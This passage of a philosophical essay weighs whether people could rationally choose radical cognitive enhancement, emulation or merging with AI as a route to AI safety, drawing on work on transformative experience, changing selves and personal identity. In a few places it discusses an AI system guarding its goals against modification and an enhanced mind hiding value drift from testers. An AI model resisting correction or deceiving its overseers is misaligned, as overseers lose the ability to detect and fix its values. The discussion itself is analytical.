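Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, *Transformative Experience*, lists two further objections. The first is that Paul thinks the unknown quality of an experience might outweigh everything the chooser knows about it, but she hasn't explained why it couldn't also outweigh the value of discovery. The second is that the value of discovery can't settle a choice between two transformative options. Edited brain cells and emulation would each reveal something, so a curious volunteer would still have no reason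 to prefer one.

Curiosity is a legitimate reason, and for some people it may be enough. But it is a strange qualification for someone others hope to trust with a great deal of power, because a person eager to discover who she will become may not be the most determined to keep her current values.

### Applying the argument to enhancement

The bioethicists David Lyreskog and Alex McKeown brought Paul's argument into the debate about enhancement. They noticed that advocates usually present enhancement as the rational thing to do, and they doubted that everyone who chose it could be choosing rationally. The argument that Lyreskog and McKeown (2022), in *On the (Non‑)Rationality of Human Enhancement and Transhumanism*, give has three premises:

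1. A choice is rational only if the person making it considers enough relevant information.
2. Nobody can get enough of that information about a transformative experience before having it.
3. Some human enhancements may be transformative experiences or lead to them.

They conclude that in some cases it may be impossible in principle for a person to make a rational decision to enhance herself.

They illustrate the first premise with a game show. A contestant who wants to win as much money as possible has to pick one of two closed boxes. One is orange and fluffy and makes a vague noise, while the other is purple and shiny and makes a loud one. She knows a lot about the boxes but nothing that helps her choose. If the host tells her that purple boxes always contain the larger prize, she has enough information. A volunteer who had read every technical paper about a procedure might likewise know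 a lot about it but nothing that helps them decide whether to undergo it.

Lyreskog and McKeown treat the second premise as largely a matter of definition, so the argument depends on whether any actual enhancement fits the definition. Learning to swim doesn't, because it rarely changes anyone deeply and a beginner can watch other people do it. Losing a limb may change someone deeply, but many people have described what it is like. But nobody has ever had an IQ of 500. Lyreskog and McKeown know that IQ is a crude measure and use the number only to mean a mind far outside the human range. They compare the people who might choose such a mind to humanity before the first spaceflight. Astronauts have since described a profound change in outlook on seeing the Earth from space, but it hasn't affected them all the same way. Buzz Aldrin came back from the moon without any sense of purpose and struggled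 with alcoholism for many years.

Among the proposals for making AI safe, this argument is strongest against the enhancements that would change a person the most. Benson-Tilsen expects a gain of at most two or three standard deviations from editing an adult's brain cells. That would take an average person to a level that millions of people have already reached, and she could talk to some of them first. They couldn't tell her what it is like to change, since they have always been that way, but she would have some idea of the result. There is probably nobody to ask about the seven standard deviations he wants, and nobody has been an emulation or formed one mind with an AI system. One of Lyreskog and McKeown's clearest cases is minds joined into a single collective mind, which a full merger would resemble.

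The authors limit their conclusion carefully. They don't think that all or even most enhancements are transformative, and they use "rational" only for choices that a person makes by her own values and preferences. They allow that someone might have another good reason to go ahead, such as wanting to explore new states of mind or to join a group whose members have already enhanced themselves. They also oppose banning transformative enhancements on these grounds, because societies let people become parents and astronauts. They would rather give volunteers a network of people to help them decide. (Whether a volunteer's agreement would count as valid legal or medical consent is a separate question.)

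In a footnote, they suggest that refusing is easier to justify than accepting, since a person already knows her present life and what she values in it. Paul doesn't accept this justification when the refusal depends on imagining the alternative. AI gives a further reason to doubt it, because a person who refuses enhancement won't keep the life she knows if other people go on to build a superintelligence. Paul herself mentions an AI system that could surpass anything a human can do as a case full of "known unknowns". A volunteer may therefore have to choose between two futures she can't imagine.

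### Treating the gap as one more uncertainty

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that the calculation can go ahead. Decision theory already handles uncertainty about the world, such as whether it will rain. In *Transformative experience and decision theory*, Pettigrew proposes handling uncertainty about one's own future utilities in the same way. The volunteer lists the different values that the outcome might turn out to have for her, assigns a probability to each, and adds up the results:

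EU = Σ p(outcome, utility function) × utility

Here a utility function states how much she would value every possible outcome. She only has to know how likely she is to assign the experience each possible value, not what it is like, and she can collect evidence about those probabilities.

His later paper has an example with invented numbers. A man is deciding whether to adopt a child, and he is certain that his application would succeed. He learns that 30% of parents value being a parent at −12, 60% value it at 3, and 10% value it at 10. If he has no reason to think that he is unusual, his expected utility from adopting is

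0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If staying childless is worth 0 to him, he should narrowly decide against adopting. He can work this out without any idea what it feels like to be a father.

Paul accepts that people can make this calculation, but she thinks that someone who replaces her own view of her future with statistics about strangers no longer makes the decision as herself. In a passage of her book that Pettigrew quotes, Paul warns of a future determined by "Big Data or Big Morality". Her example is Sally, who has always believed that a child would make her happy but decides against having one because, according to research, parents are less satisfied. Paul finds this way of choosing bizarre.

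Pettigrew replies that Sally would not be deferring to the majority. Someone who reads a survey in which 70% of people put a high value on being a parent might conclude that she has a 70% chance of feeling the same way. She would stop relying on the survey if she learned that the people in it disagreed with her about everything else, which shows that she was using their answers to find out about herself. Bykvist similarly argues that if Sally wants a child because she expects to be happy, evidence about whether she would be happy serves her own aim. Pettigrew and Bykvist are more convincing here, because a patient who asks earlier patients how they got on with an implant is still making her own decision.

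The philosopher Sarah Moss has a different objection to the statistics. The figures for parents in general may not hold for adoptive parents, gay fathers or people with little family support, and the man in the example belongs to several such groups. Moss argues that when the stakes are high, he can't act on a probability unless he can rule out that the figures for those groups are very different. Pettigrew points out that a doctor would face the same difficulty with a treatment that cured 98% of the patients in a trial and made the other 2% much worse, since her patient might also belong to an unusual group. If Moss is right, the problem is about evidence in general and has little to do with transformative experience.

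### The first person to be enhanced

The doctor has a trial to learn from, though, and the man who wants to adopt has millions of parents. The first person to undergo a radical enhancement would have no earlier cases to learn from, so she would have no comparison group to choose.

Pettigrew has shown that the volunteer's ignorance doesn't stop her from using his formula, but she would have to make up the probabilities, and the result would only be as good as her guesses. Suppose she thinks that enhanced life will be worth either +40 or −40 to her. If she gives the good outcome a 60% chance, the expected value is +8 and she should accept. If she gives it a 40% chance, the expected value is −8 and she should refuse. Nobody could show that one of these guesses was better than the other. The values of +40 and −40 are invented too. Paul says that people have no reasonable way to narrow down the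 range of values that parenthood might have for them. People know far more about parenthood than anyone knows about being an emulation.

She could improve them if researchers went slowly. The first volunteers could have a small enhancement and report back, the next could have a slightly larger one, and so on, so that each new group could ask the one just before it. This would suit gene editing or implants better than emulation, where the first step is the largest. It would also add years to plans that are already short of time.

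Emulation has one possible advantage. Paul concedes that a person could do the calculation if a perfect duplicate of her had the experience first and told her what values to assign. Paul is writing about having a baby, so she reasonably dismisses this as irrelevant science fiction. But an emulated person might be able to copy herself, let technicians enhance the copy, and ask it how things had gone. That would help with every decision after the initial scan, but not with a living person's decision to be scanned.

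Even good testimony that people are happy after a procedure may not justify choosing it. In her 2019 reply, Paul supposes that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the front of the brain, seems content afterwards. Their contentment would be a poor reason to have one. Likewise, vampires may be delighted to be vampires, but this shows only that people who become vampires acquire a vampire's tastes. An enhanced volunteer who reports that she is very happy might have benefited from the procedure, or it might have changed what makes her happy. Testimony can tell later volunteers how they would probably feel, but they would still have to decide how much the feelings of their altered selves should count.

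### Whether the feeling has to decide the matter

Several philosophers reply to Paul that people needn't base these decisions on what the experience would be like. Kauppinen argues that achievement, friendship, the use of one's abilities and a meaningful life are good for people apart from how they feel, and that people can rationally base life choices on these goods. Chang concludes in *Transformative Choices* that standard theories of rational choice face no difficulty when a later event or experience is what transforms the chooser.

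Bykvist imagines a man whose crystal ball tells him exactly how happy and wealthy he would be as a father, how his career would go, how pleasant or unpleasant it would all be, and how happy the child would be. The man still says he can't decide, because he doesn't know the precise texture of the experience. Bykvist calls such a person a "texture fetishist" and thinks there are very few of them. If he is right, most people could decide using the kinds of facts that others can tell them.

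Paul answers that people care about the experience because they have to give something up for it. Her example is a man blind from birth who is considering an operation that would let him see. He might enjoy watching films and sunsets with his family. But he would probably find it harder to get around, since he has spent a lifetime developing skills that don't depend on sight, and his relationships would change too. He wants to know what seeing is like to judge whether it is worth those losses. Paul agrees that moral and other objective values count, but says that in choices like his they often "do not decide the matter".

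She also thinks that the unknown part might overwhelm the rest. A woman might want children to pass on her genes, and she can know in advance that having a child would achieve this. But if being a mother turned out to be wonderful or terrible enough, her satisfaction about the genes would hardly matter. Villiger goes further and holds that the unknown value of an experience can always overwhelm the values a person can assess beforehand.

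"Always" is hard to accept, and Paul's own 2015 paper contains a counterexample. She says in a footnote that swamping can also work in the other direction. If the Australian tourist industry offered foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, they could rationally accept without knowing how it tasted, because no taste would be bad enough to outweigh the money. She also notes that people used to have children because they needed an heir or help on the farm, and accepts that choosing for such reasons can be rational. She doubts that many high-stakes personal choices today are like this, but says someone could try to make the case for a particular one.

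### When the reason is safety

Someone might volunteer for enhancement to help prevent an AI catastrophe rather than for how it feels. This volunteer is like a recruit who joins the army to stop an invasion. The recruit can't imagine combat but knows what will happen to his town if nobody fights, and it would be strange to call him irrational for enlisting.

Lyreskog and McKeown anticipate this reply and don't fully accept it. They say that if a person has no rational grounds of her own for an enhancement, this casts doubt on the claim that she should have it for the sake of society or even the survival of the species. But her own grounds can include concern for other people. Whether that concern is enough depends on how much good she would do compared with how bad enhanced life might be for her.

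Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that by the volunteer's own values a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and that the felt value of enhanced life lies somewhere between −40 and +40. She has no idea where. A research programme that cannot go ahead without her would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points:

0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Even if enhanced life is as bad as it could be, she comes out ahead by 10. She doesn't need Pettigrew's probabilities or anyone's testimony, because nothing she could learn about the experience would change her decision. The same is true of any programme that reduces the risk by more than 4 percentage points, since 4% of 1,000 is 40.

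Now suppose that the programme has plenty of other volunteers and that her joining would reduce the risk by only 0.001 of a percentage point:

0.00001 × 1,000 = 0.01

Her total could then be anything from −39.99 to +40.01. Safety has almost no effect on it, so she faces Paul's problem again. She may sincerely say that her reason is safety, but whether she is choosing well depends almost entirely on what enhanced life is like.

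The two cases can describe the same programme. If 5,000 volunteers each reduced the risk by 0.001 of a point, and their contributions added up, they would together reduce it by 5 points. If they all have the same values, each would rather that everyone joined than that nobody did, even if enhanced life turned out to be worth −40, because each would gain 50 from the lower risk. But in that worst case, each would do better still by not joining while the others did. An agreement that takes effect only when enough people have signed would help. Without one, a person can't justify her own small part by pointing to the importance of the whole programme.

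The answer also depends on how much the volunteer cares about strangers. In the example, a catastrophe is only 25 times as bad as the worst enhanced life, which makes sense for someone who cares about the world but gives far more weight to her own life. If the catastrophe would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by 0.001 of a percentage point saves 80,000 lives on average, and a completely impartial volunteer would think that outweighed any misery of her own. But nobody can confidently estimate such a small change in risk, or even be sure that it would be a reduction. Few people are that impartial, either. Although Pettigrew defends the use of statistics, he agrees with Paul that someone who decides by the values of an objective morality instead of her own will be alienated from her choice. This is a reason for researchers not to use the 80,000 lives to persuade a volunteer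 who doesn't already think that way.

The limits of −40 and +40 also matter. They may be reasonable for a modest enhancement that ends when the person dies. But an emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would experience a thousand years in one calendar year, and if those years were bad, −40 might be far too mild. With a lower limit of −400, the programme would have to reduce the risk by more than 40 percentage points before the volunteer could ignore how enhanced life might feel. A reliable way to stop would limit how bad the worst case could be for her.

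The most important assumption is that the enhanced people still pursue the aim, because the 50 units come from what they do afterwards. Suppose the volunteer in the first case might lose interest in safety after the procedure, and the programme would then achieve nothing. Its expected value is then 50 units multiplied by the chance that she keeps her aim, so that chance must be above 80% for the programme to outweigh the worst that enhanced life could be. If losing the aim would instead lead her to do as much harm as she would have done good, the chance must be above 90%, and if it is below 50%, the programme makes a catastrophe more likely.

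Paul insists that in life-changing decisions the new experience and the new preferences come together, because the experience changes the person. A volunteer who enhances herself for safety may be able to ignore how her new mind will feel, but she still has to predict what it will want. Gradual testing would give her some evidence about that, and colleagues could observe what earlier volunteers did as well as what they said. For emulation, nobody yet has grounds for putting the chance at 80% or any other figure.

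## Whose values should decide when the choice changes them?

Even if the volunteer could predict exactly what her enhanced self would want, she would still have a problem. A rational person is supposed to pick the option she values most, but which option the volunteer values most depends on what she chooses. Today she would rather stay as she is, but if she goes ahead she will prefer being enhanced, and both preferences are hers.

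The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, thought that decision theory works only for middle-sized choices, much as Newton's physics works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. A big decision changes the person who makes it and can't be undone. The person knows this when deciding, and the rejected option stays on their mind. In one of her examples, a man hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring when they did. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. Ullmann-Margalit calls the man before the change Old Person and the man after it New Person. Old Person disapproved of what he would become, but New Person approved, and it isn't obvious which of them should judge whether he chose well.

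A man deciding whether to have a child could ask himself which preferences he would prefer to have. But Pettigrew (2021) points out in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. Once he is a father, he likes quiet evenings at home, and he also likes being the kind of man who likes them. A volunteer who cared less about other people after a procedure might be just as content with her new character.

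### A promise to a younger self

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who tries to settle the matter in advance. He will inherit a vast estate in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he does ask, she should think of that man as "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

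Usually, the person who received a promise can cancel it. There are exceptions when something clouds his judgment, such as a smoker's craving for the cigarettes he told a friend to withhold. But the nobleman is thinking clearly and has simply changed his mind. Parfit suggests that his wife could still reasonably refuse him. She made her promise to the young man, and only the young man could release her from it. (She needn't believe that her husband has literally died.)

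An enhancement programme could copy this arrangement. Before the procedure, a volunteer could have her colleagues promise not to let her make certain decisions if her aims changed, whatever she said afterwards.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the reasoning also counts against the young man. If the older man is different enough that he can't cancel the promise, then the younger man was giving away someone else's inheritance. The wife will have changed over twenty years too, so perhaps she is no longer the person who promised. Beck adds that if her husband's change of mind counts as a kind of death, she may be his widow. These objections are fair, because the young man wants to own his later self's land without being bound by his later self's wishes, and he needs some further reason to justify that.

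### Averaging the two selves

Pettigrew (2018) argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that the choice should reflect the values of a person's past, present and future selves, which he treats as members of a group. The present self makes the decision on behalf of the whole group. She gives each self a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and scores each option by the weighted average of the values those selves put on it.

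Suppose the volunteer now values staying as she is at 6 and being enhanced at 2. If she stays, her values won't change. If she goes ahead, her enhanced self will value being enhanced at 10. With a weight of α on her present self and 1 − α on her later self, the scores are:

Staying: 6α + 6(1 − α) = 6

Enhancing: 2α + 10(1 − α) = 10 − 8α

Enhancing wins only if α is below one half. If she gives her present self 60% of the weight, enhancing scores 5.2 and she should stay as she is. If she gives it 40%, enhancing scores 6.8 and she should go ahead. (To keep things simple, the example leaves out her past selves and treats her whole future as one self.)

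The calculation ignores what the enhanced self would think of having stayed behind. Pettigrew defends this with a story about two set menus. The first comes with a pill that makes the diner love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more, and dessert is the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes him hate both, though ice cream slightly less, and dessert is the ice cream. The first menu is obviously better, even though he will eat his sorbet wishing it were ice cream. The comparison should depend on how much each self values the life it gets. Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, likewise holds that how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant to what is prudent. "I'll be glad I did it" is therefore a poor argument for enhancement by itself, since the volunteer might also be glad if she refused.

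In ordinary life, it makes sense to give some weight to what our later selves will value. Pettigrew imagines a man who can pay an extra £50 into his pension now in return for a theme park trip when he is ninety. He loves rollercoasters today, but he may not by then.

But giving every self equal weight can favor learning to like oppression over campaigning against it. Suppose a woman values life in her oppressive society at 2. She could campaign for modest reforms that would raise this to 4 without changing her values. Or she could learn to like the oppression, so that her future self valued it at 10. With equal weights on one past, one present and one future self, campaigning scores 4 and adapting scores (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7. Pettigrew, who supplies the structure of this example but not the numbers, calls the result intolerable. He recommends giving less weight to selves whose values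 are further from the present self's, and says a person may give no weight at all to a future self who has come to value oppression.

This helps, but it may not help enough. In the volunteer's case, the enhanced self needs a weight of more than

(6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 1/2

for enhancing to win. If the procedure made her so enthusiastic that she valued the result at 42, a weight of just over 4/40, or one tenth, would be enough. At 402, it would take only one hundredth. A procedure that left people ecstatic about having had it would therefore be easier to justify than one that left them merely satisfied. Pettigrew replies that as a later self's values become more extreme, they also move further away, so its weight falls. But the weight has to fall fast enough to cancel the growing enthusiasm, and nothing in the method guarantees that it will. It is also unclear how to tell whether the enhanced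 self's 10 and the present self's 6 are on the same scale. And an emulation that lived for a thousand years would have so many later selves that even small weights on each could outvote the person who signed the form.

Burri's (2022) *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves* criticizes favoring similar selves. Pettigrew describes Fernando, who can commit himself now to giving a tenth of his pension to charity, knowing that he will regret it when he retires. Favoring similar selves supports the commitment, which seems right. Burri reverses the case with Fernanda, who would like to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits but knows that in retirement she would rather give it to charity. The same rule now supports locking in the portraits. Burri thinks that Fernanda could reasonably give more weight to her later self because its values are morally better, and that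 Pettigrew's method can accommodate this. But the method then relies on a judgment about which values are better, and people who disagree about enhancement will often disagree about that too.

### Approval that the procedure creates

Pettigrew asks what a person should choose for the sake of her own life. The volunteer will have to live as the enhanced self, so she can reasonably consider how that self will feel. But people who propose enhancement to keep AI aligned want a powerful mind to keep acting on values that humans hold now, so they can't count approval that comes from values the procedure created.

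Suppose the procedure will make the volunteer cleverer, but could either leave her as kind as before or make her care only about expanding her own mind. She would rate her new life at 10 either way. If we gave the two later selves equal weight, both results would get the same score. A misaligned AI system would also approve of a world arranged to suit its goals, but its approval is not a reason to build it.

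Giving less weight to distant values would separate the two results, but only because it uses the volunteer's present values as the standard. For alignment, then, α should be 1. Enhancing scores 2 and staying scores 6, so the volunteer should refuse unless her present values give her some other reason to accept, which they may well do. If the 2 measured only what enhanced life would be worth to her personally, she could add whatever value she now puts on preventing a catastrophe, but nothing for how pleased she would be afterwards.

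Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, recognizes the problem of manufactured approval. The paper is about nudges, in which a government steers people by changing how it presents a choice without removing any options. One proposed test is whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. He rejects this test because a nudge toward parenthood could pass it simply by turning people into parents, who then love their children. He proposes using weighted averages instead, both before and after the nudge. In his example, a man values childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a father he would value parenthood at 128. With three quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood scores

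3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38

This is more than 12, and the option would also score higher by the weights he would use afterwards, so the government may nudge him into a life he currently doesn't want. Some people may accept such a nudge toward parenthood. But a company whose implant made its users love the implant could use the same calculation to justify its advertising.

### Refusing the pill

If only present values should count, a volunteer has a strong reason to resist any change to them. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a capable AI system would likewise try by default to protect its goals from modification, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. Yudkowsky illustrates the idea by imagining that someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses, even if told he would enjoy the killing, because he doesn't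 want people to die and can see that he would kill them after taking the pill.

Gandhi is right about the pill, but a rule against ever letting one's values change would also prevent moral learning. A young man who despises foreigners might foresee that living abroad would make him like them, and the rule would forbid him to go. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, suggests that earlier generations might have prevented changes in sexual morality, or in what counts as a good reason for war, if they had foreseen them. Pettigrew makes a similar objection to the theory that a rational person chooses the plan that best fits her present preferences and then sticks to it. If the plan covered her whole life, it would never be rational for her to form a new preference and act on it.

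Defenders of fixed goals can reply that only ultimate aims need protecting. Perhaps the young man always cared about decent people and just learned that foreigners are decent. On this view, Gandhi could take a pill that taught him history, since new facts would change only how he pursued his aims. This reply covers many cases of moral learning. But people often can't tell which of their concerns are ultimate until those concerns are tested. If the young man hadn't cared about foreigners at all, decent or not, coming to care about them would change an ultimate aim, and most people would call that an improvement.

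### Change that a person can steer

The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a middle position between accepting every new value and refusing them all. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully have. A student signs up for a class on classical music because she suspects the music has something in it she can't yet hear. She can't give a music lover's reasons for going, but the reasons she has are enough to start with. As she practices listening, she gets a better idea of what she was after, and if she finds nothing there, she can stop. Her new taste is partly her own achievement. Gandhi's case is different because he doesn't suspect that murder has some value he has yet to appreciate.

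Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, builds on Callard to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate value change. A change is legitimate if the person directs it herself and remains able to notice and correct mistakes. It is illegitimate if something else changes her values while bypassing or weakening this ability, for example if an AI assistant reshapes a user's interests to make him easier to predict. Ammann also thinks preventing legitimate change can be harmful, because people have a right to shape what they care about. On her account, the murder pill is therefore illegitimate, but the young man does not have to stay at home.

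Some enhancements would pass this test. If a treatment makes a woman quicker and she then changes her mind over several years of reading and argument, she has directed the change about as much as any university student does. An operation that reduces her concern for others while she is unconscious fails, even if she signed a consent form. A treatment for reasoning is harder to judge if it alters her motivation as a side effect. Afterwards, she would probably find arguments for what she now wanted, and be better at finding them than before, so the change might feel the same to her as learning.

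One safeguard is to ask whether unenhanced people can follow and accept her reasons. But if her abilities were far beyond theirs, they couldn't tell her best insights from her rationalizations and would have to reject both.

Blackford doubts that radical enhancement can be an aspiration yet. A medical student can form some idea, however naive, of who she will become by watching doctors at work, but a volunteer for radical enhancement has no one to watch. He compares the volunteer to a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself", which Callard would call an adventure, though radical enhancement carries far more risk.

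### Judging by human standards

According to Blackford, the philosopher Nicholas Agar supports moderate enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what is currently possible for humans, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond that. Editing an adult's genes to make her as clever as people who already exist would be moderate. The seven standard deviations that Benson-Tilsen wants would almost certainly be radical, as would a much faster emulation.

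Agar believes value is partly relative to species, so some experiences and ways of living that humans rightly value may be worthless to another kind of being. Radical enhancement would change the standards by which a person judges her life, and Agar expects serious losses by the standards she had as a human. She might lose her attachment to the people and causes she loves now. If she no longer aged, she might become so afraid of accidental death that she hardly dared to do anything. Agar thinks people who understood this would prefer to stay roughly as they are.

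Blackford replies that the prediction about fear is speculative and that humans don't share one detailed set of values. Many people resent the limits of a human body and want to escape them, which is itself a human desire. Few people want to keep all their present values forever, so a change in values is not automatically a loss. He thinks Agar's argument depends mostly on the fact that enhancement would change people's standards, which many ordinary choices also do.

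This is a good answer for someone choosing only for herself, but it works less well when other people are counting on the values she has now. Blackford himself says it would be a serious problem if enhanced and unenhanced people stopped feeling empathy for each other. But human standards also give people a strong reason to prevent an AI catastrophe. If radical enhancement were the only way to prevent one, even someone who agreed with Agar about the losses might think them worth accepting.

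### When a smarter self knows better

An enhanced person would have more than different tastes. She might also know more and reason better, and people usually defer to someone who does. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for deferring to one's own later opinions, called the reflection principle. It holds that a person's present confidence in a claim should be the average of the levels of confidence she might have later, each weighted by its probability:

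P(claim) = Σ P(later confidence is pᵢ) × pᵢ

If she is certain that tomorrow she will be either 60% or 70% confident of rain on Saturday, and thinks both are equally likely, she should be 65% confident now.

The philosopher David Christensen objected to this principle in 1991 with an imaginary drug that convinces people they can fly. Someone who has just taken it knows what she will soon believe, but she shouldn't start believing it now. In Pettigrew's version, a person who has eaten magic mushrooms expects to be sure in ten minutes that he is floating in outer space. A weaker form of the principle avoids such cases by requiring a person to defer to her later opinions only if she knows that they will be rational and that she will reach them from her present ones by a rational process.

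Nobody knows whether an enhancement procedure would be more like an education or more like the drug. Suppose a volunteer's present evidence makes her 20% confident that insects can suffer, and she learns that after the procedure she would be 90% confident. She thinks there is an even chance that better reasoning would be responsible. Otherwise, the new opinion would be a side effect and would tell her nothing about insects. Her confidence should now be

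0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

If she thought there was only a one in ten chance that better reasoning was responsible, the answer would be 27%. She can therefore defer to her later self to a greater or lesser degree, but she has to use her present judgment to decide how far to trust the procedure.

Whether she should defer about values as well depends on what values are. If there are facts about what is valuable, a smarter self might know more of them, and the same calculation would apply. But if a person's values are simply what she cares about, there is nothing for the later self to be better informed about, and Pettigrew thinks that no similar rule applies. When Fernando retires, for example, he stops wanting to give to charity without having discovered anything about it.

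A volunteer who was unsure which view is right could plan to trust her enhanced self about whether a safety method will work, while keeping her present view of how much other people's lives matter. The division wouldn't be perfect, because an enhanced self with different aims might know whether the method works and have a reason to lie about it.

### Twenty small steps

Blackford recommends that people approach radical enhancement through a series of moderate ones, taking stock after each. Besides giving later volunteers someone to learn from, this would let researchers stop if something went wrong. But small risks add up. Suppose the plan depends on a volunteer's commitment to protecting other people, and each of 20 steps preserves it with probability 0.95. If the risks are independent, the probability that it survives all 20 is

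0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

Each step looks fairly safe, yet she will probably lose the commitment before the end. For a 90% chance of keeping it throughout, each step would need about a 99.5% chance of preserving it. The risks might not be independent, since a method that did no harm in the first ten steps might also be harmless in later ones. But later steps would also take her further from anything researchers had tested.

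The commitment could also fade gradually. If each step made her care 5% less, after 20 steps she would care about 36% as much as she did at the start. No single step would look alarming, and each self might find the next one acceptable. Testers would therefore have to compare her with records from before the first step as well as with how she was last month.

Checks between steps could help a lot if the steps were reversible. Suppose a check caught four out of five losses, and technicians could fully undo the step whenever it did. The risk of an unnoticed loss would fall to about 1% per step, and the commitment would survive all 20 steps with a probability of about 0.8. But if the procedure permanently altered her brain cells, a check could stop her from going further but couldn't restore what she had lost.

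A check would most easily catch changes that show up in ordinary behavior. Testers could compare a volunteer's answers to moral questions with her earlier ones, look at how she spends her time and money, and ask her family whether she has become colder. They could also give her chances to cheat when she thinks nobody is watching. These methods would probably reveal a large, sudden loss of concern for others, but they would be much less likely to reveal a change that mattered only once she had enormous power, because no safe test can give her that power.

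She might also hide the change. If she loses the commitment at step 12, she has the same reason to protect her new values that Gandhi had to protect his old ones, and an honest answer might lead the researchers to reverse the step. By then, she may be cleverer than the people testing her.

The tests could also narrow what people pay attention to, a problem Ammann describes in schools. When schools adopt grade averages, students and teachers pay more attention to what the grades measure and less to qualities such as curiosity and wisdom. The people running an enhancement programme that scored volunteers for kindness might similarly stop noticing whatever the score left out. They would then keep the volunteers who scored well and treat the scores as proof that the volunteers' values were intact.

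Somebody also has to judge the results, which is harder than what the nobleman's wife had to do, because her husband told her plainly that he wanted his land back. Unenhanced judges would mostly keep their original values, but they would find each new version of the volunteer harder to understand. Enhanced judges could follow her reasoning, but their own values might have drifted in the same direction, in which case nothing would seem wrong to them. An emulation could leave an unmodified copy of itself as a judge. The copy would have exactly the values that everyone wanted to protect, but it would be no better than the original person at understanding a much smarter mind.

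## Would the enhanced or merged being still be you, and does that matter?

Keeping an unmodified copy of an emulation as a judge might reassure other people about the emulation's values, but it should worry the volunteer, because if there can be two of her, perhaps neither is her. Weighing the preferences of her present self against those of a later self makes sense only if the later self is still her. Agreeing to the procedure would mean agreeing to die if it kills her and leaves somebody else in her place.

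### Four theories of what a person is

Imagine a customer in 2045 at a shop called the Center for Mind Design. She can buy Human Calculator, which would give her the mathematical abilities of a savant, or Zen Garden, which would give her the meditative states of a Zen master. The shop may soon offer Merge, a series of enhancements that would move all her mental functions to the cloud over five years. *Could You Merge With AI?* (Turner and Schneider, 2020) uses this example to argue that she should find out what she is before she buys anything. Philosophers call the features a thing can't exist without its "essential properties". If Merge removes one of hers, buying it amounts to suicide, even if the resulting being is clever and long-lived.

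Turner and Schneider compare four theories of what those properties are. On brain-based materialism, a person is essentially her body and brain, and her thinking can't move to another material. On the soul theory, she is something immaterial. Psychological theories hold that she persists through psychological continuity, meaning overlapping chains of memory, belief, intention and character. On the no-self view, which has Buddhist roots, there are experiences but nobody who has them, so there is nobody to survive. The theories give different advice about each kind of enhancement:

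| Theory | A chip beside intact brain tissue | Gradual replacement of the brain | Destructive scan and upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-based | She survives, unless the change is too drastic | She dies at some point along the way | She dies |
| Soul | She survives if her soul stays with her | She survives if her soul stays with her | She survives if her soul moves to the computer |
| Psychological | She survives if her memories and character do | She survives if her memories and character do | She may survive, but a second copy would have an equal claim |
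| No-self | There is nobody to survive | There is nobody to survive | There is nobody to survive |

Nobody knows how to check whether a soul has moved to an upload, so the soul theory is little help to someone deciding whether to upload. Someone who accepts the no-self view can ignore survival and decide on other grounds, such as how much suffering would result. Most of the argument about uploading is therefore between the brain-based and psychological theories, and philosophers are far from agreeing. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers in which 34% favored a psychological view and 17% a biological one. When asked about a machine that destroys a traveler's body and builds an exact duplicate out of new matter, 38% leaned toward calling this survival and 31% toward calling it death.

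### Whether a mind is a program

People who want to merge with AI often think of the mind as software that could move from a brain to a computer, as a file moves between laptops. Turner and Schneider object that a program is only a list of instructions. Like an equation, it has no location and can't cause anything, whereas a person has a location, lives through time and acts on the world. This shows that a person isn't a program, though a defender of the software view can reply that a person is a running program. A spreadsheet open on a laptop does have a location, and it drains the battery. But two laptops can run the same spreadsheet at once, so running the same program as someone isn't enough to make a computer that person.

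In a 2019 Nautilus extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider uses Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan* to illustrate the problem. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumor and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He expects to wake up healthy, but he climbs out of the scanner still with the tumor. The android takes over his possessions and legal identity, and he moves to a retirement home on the moon. If having the right pattern were enough to be Jake, both of them would be Jake. But they are in different places and will soon be thinking different things, so Schneider concludes that a pattern isn't enough. She considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. This correctly identifies the man in the scanner as Jake, but it also means that nobody survives as an upload.

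One way to defend uploading is to say that a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. On this view, the android would be Jake if the scan had destroyed the original. But then whether the android is Jake depends on events outside it, since a technician could stop it from being Jake by leaving the original alive. Another defense is that Jake splits in two and survives, in the sense that matters, as both. *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) also concludes that the prospect of many copies doesn't undermine the hope of a digital afterlife.

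### Replacing a brain a little at a time

Chalmers thinks slow replacement is safer than scanning. Suppose that each month, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain with circuits that respond to every signal exactly as the old tissue did. After 100 months, his brain has no biological tissue left. If Dave survives the first month, and each later month changes no more than the first, it is hard to say when he could have died. Anyone who picks a month would have to say which neuron made the difference, and ordinary people lose neurons without dying.

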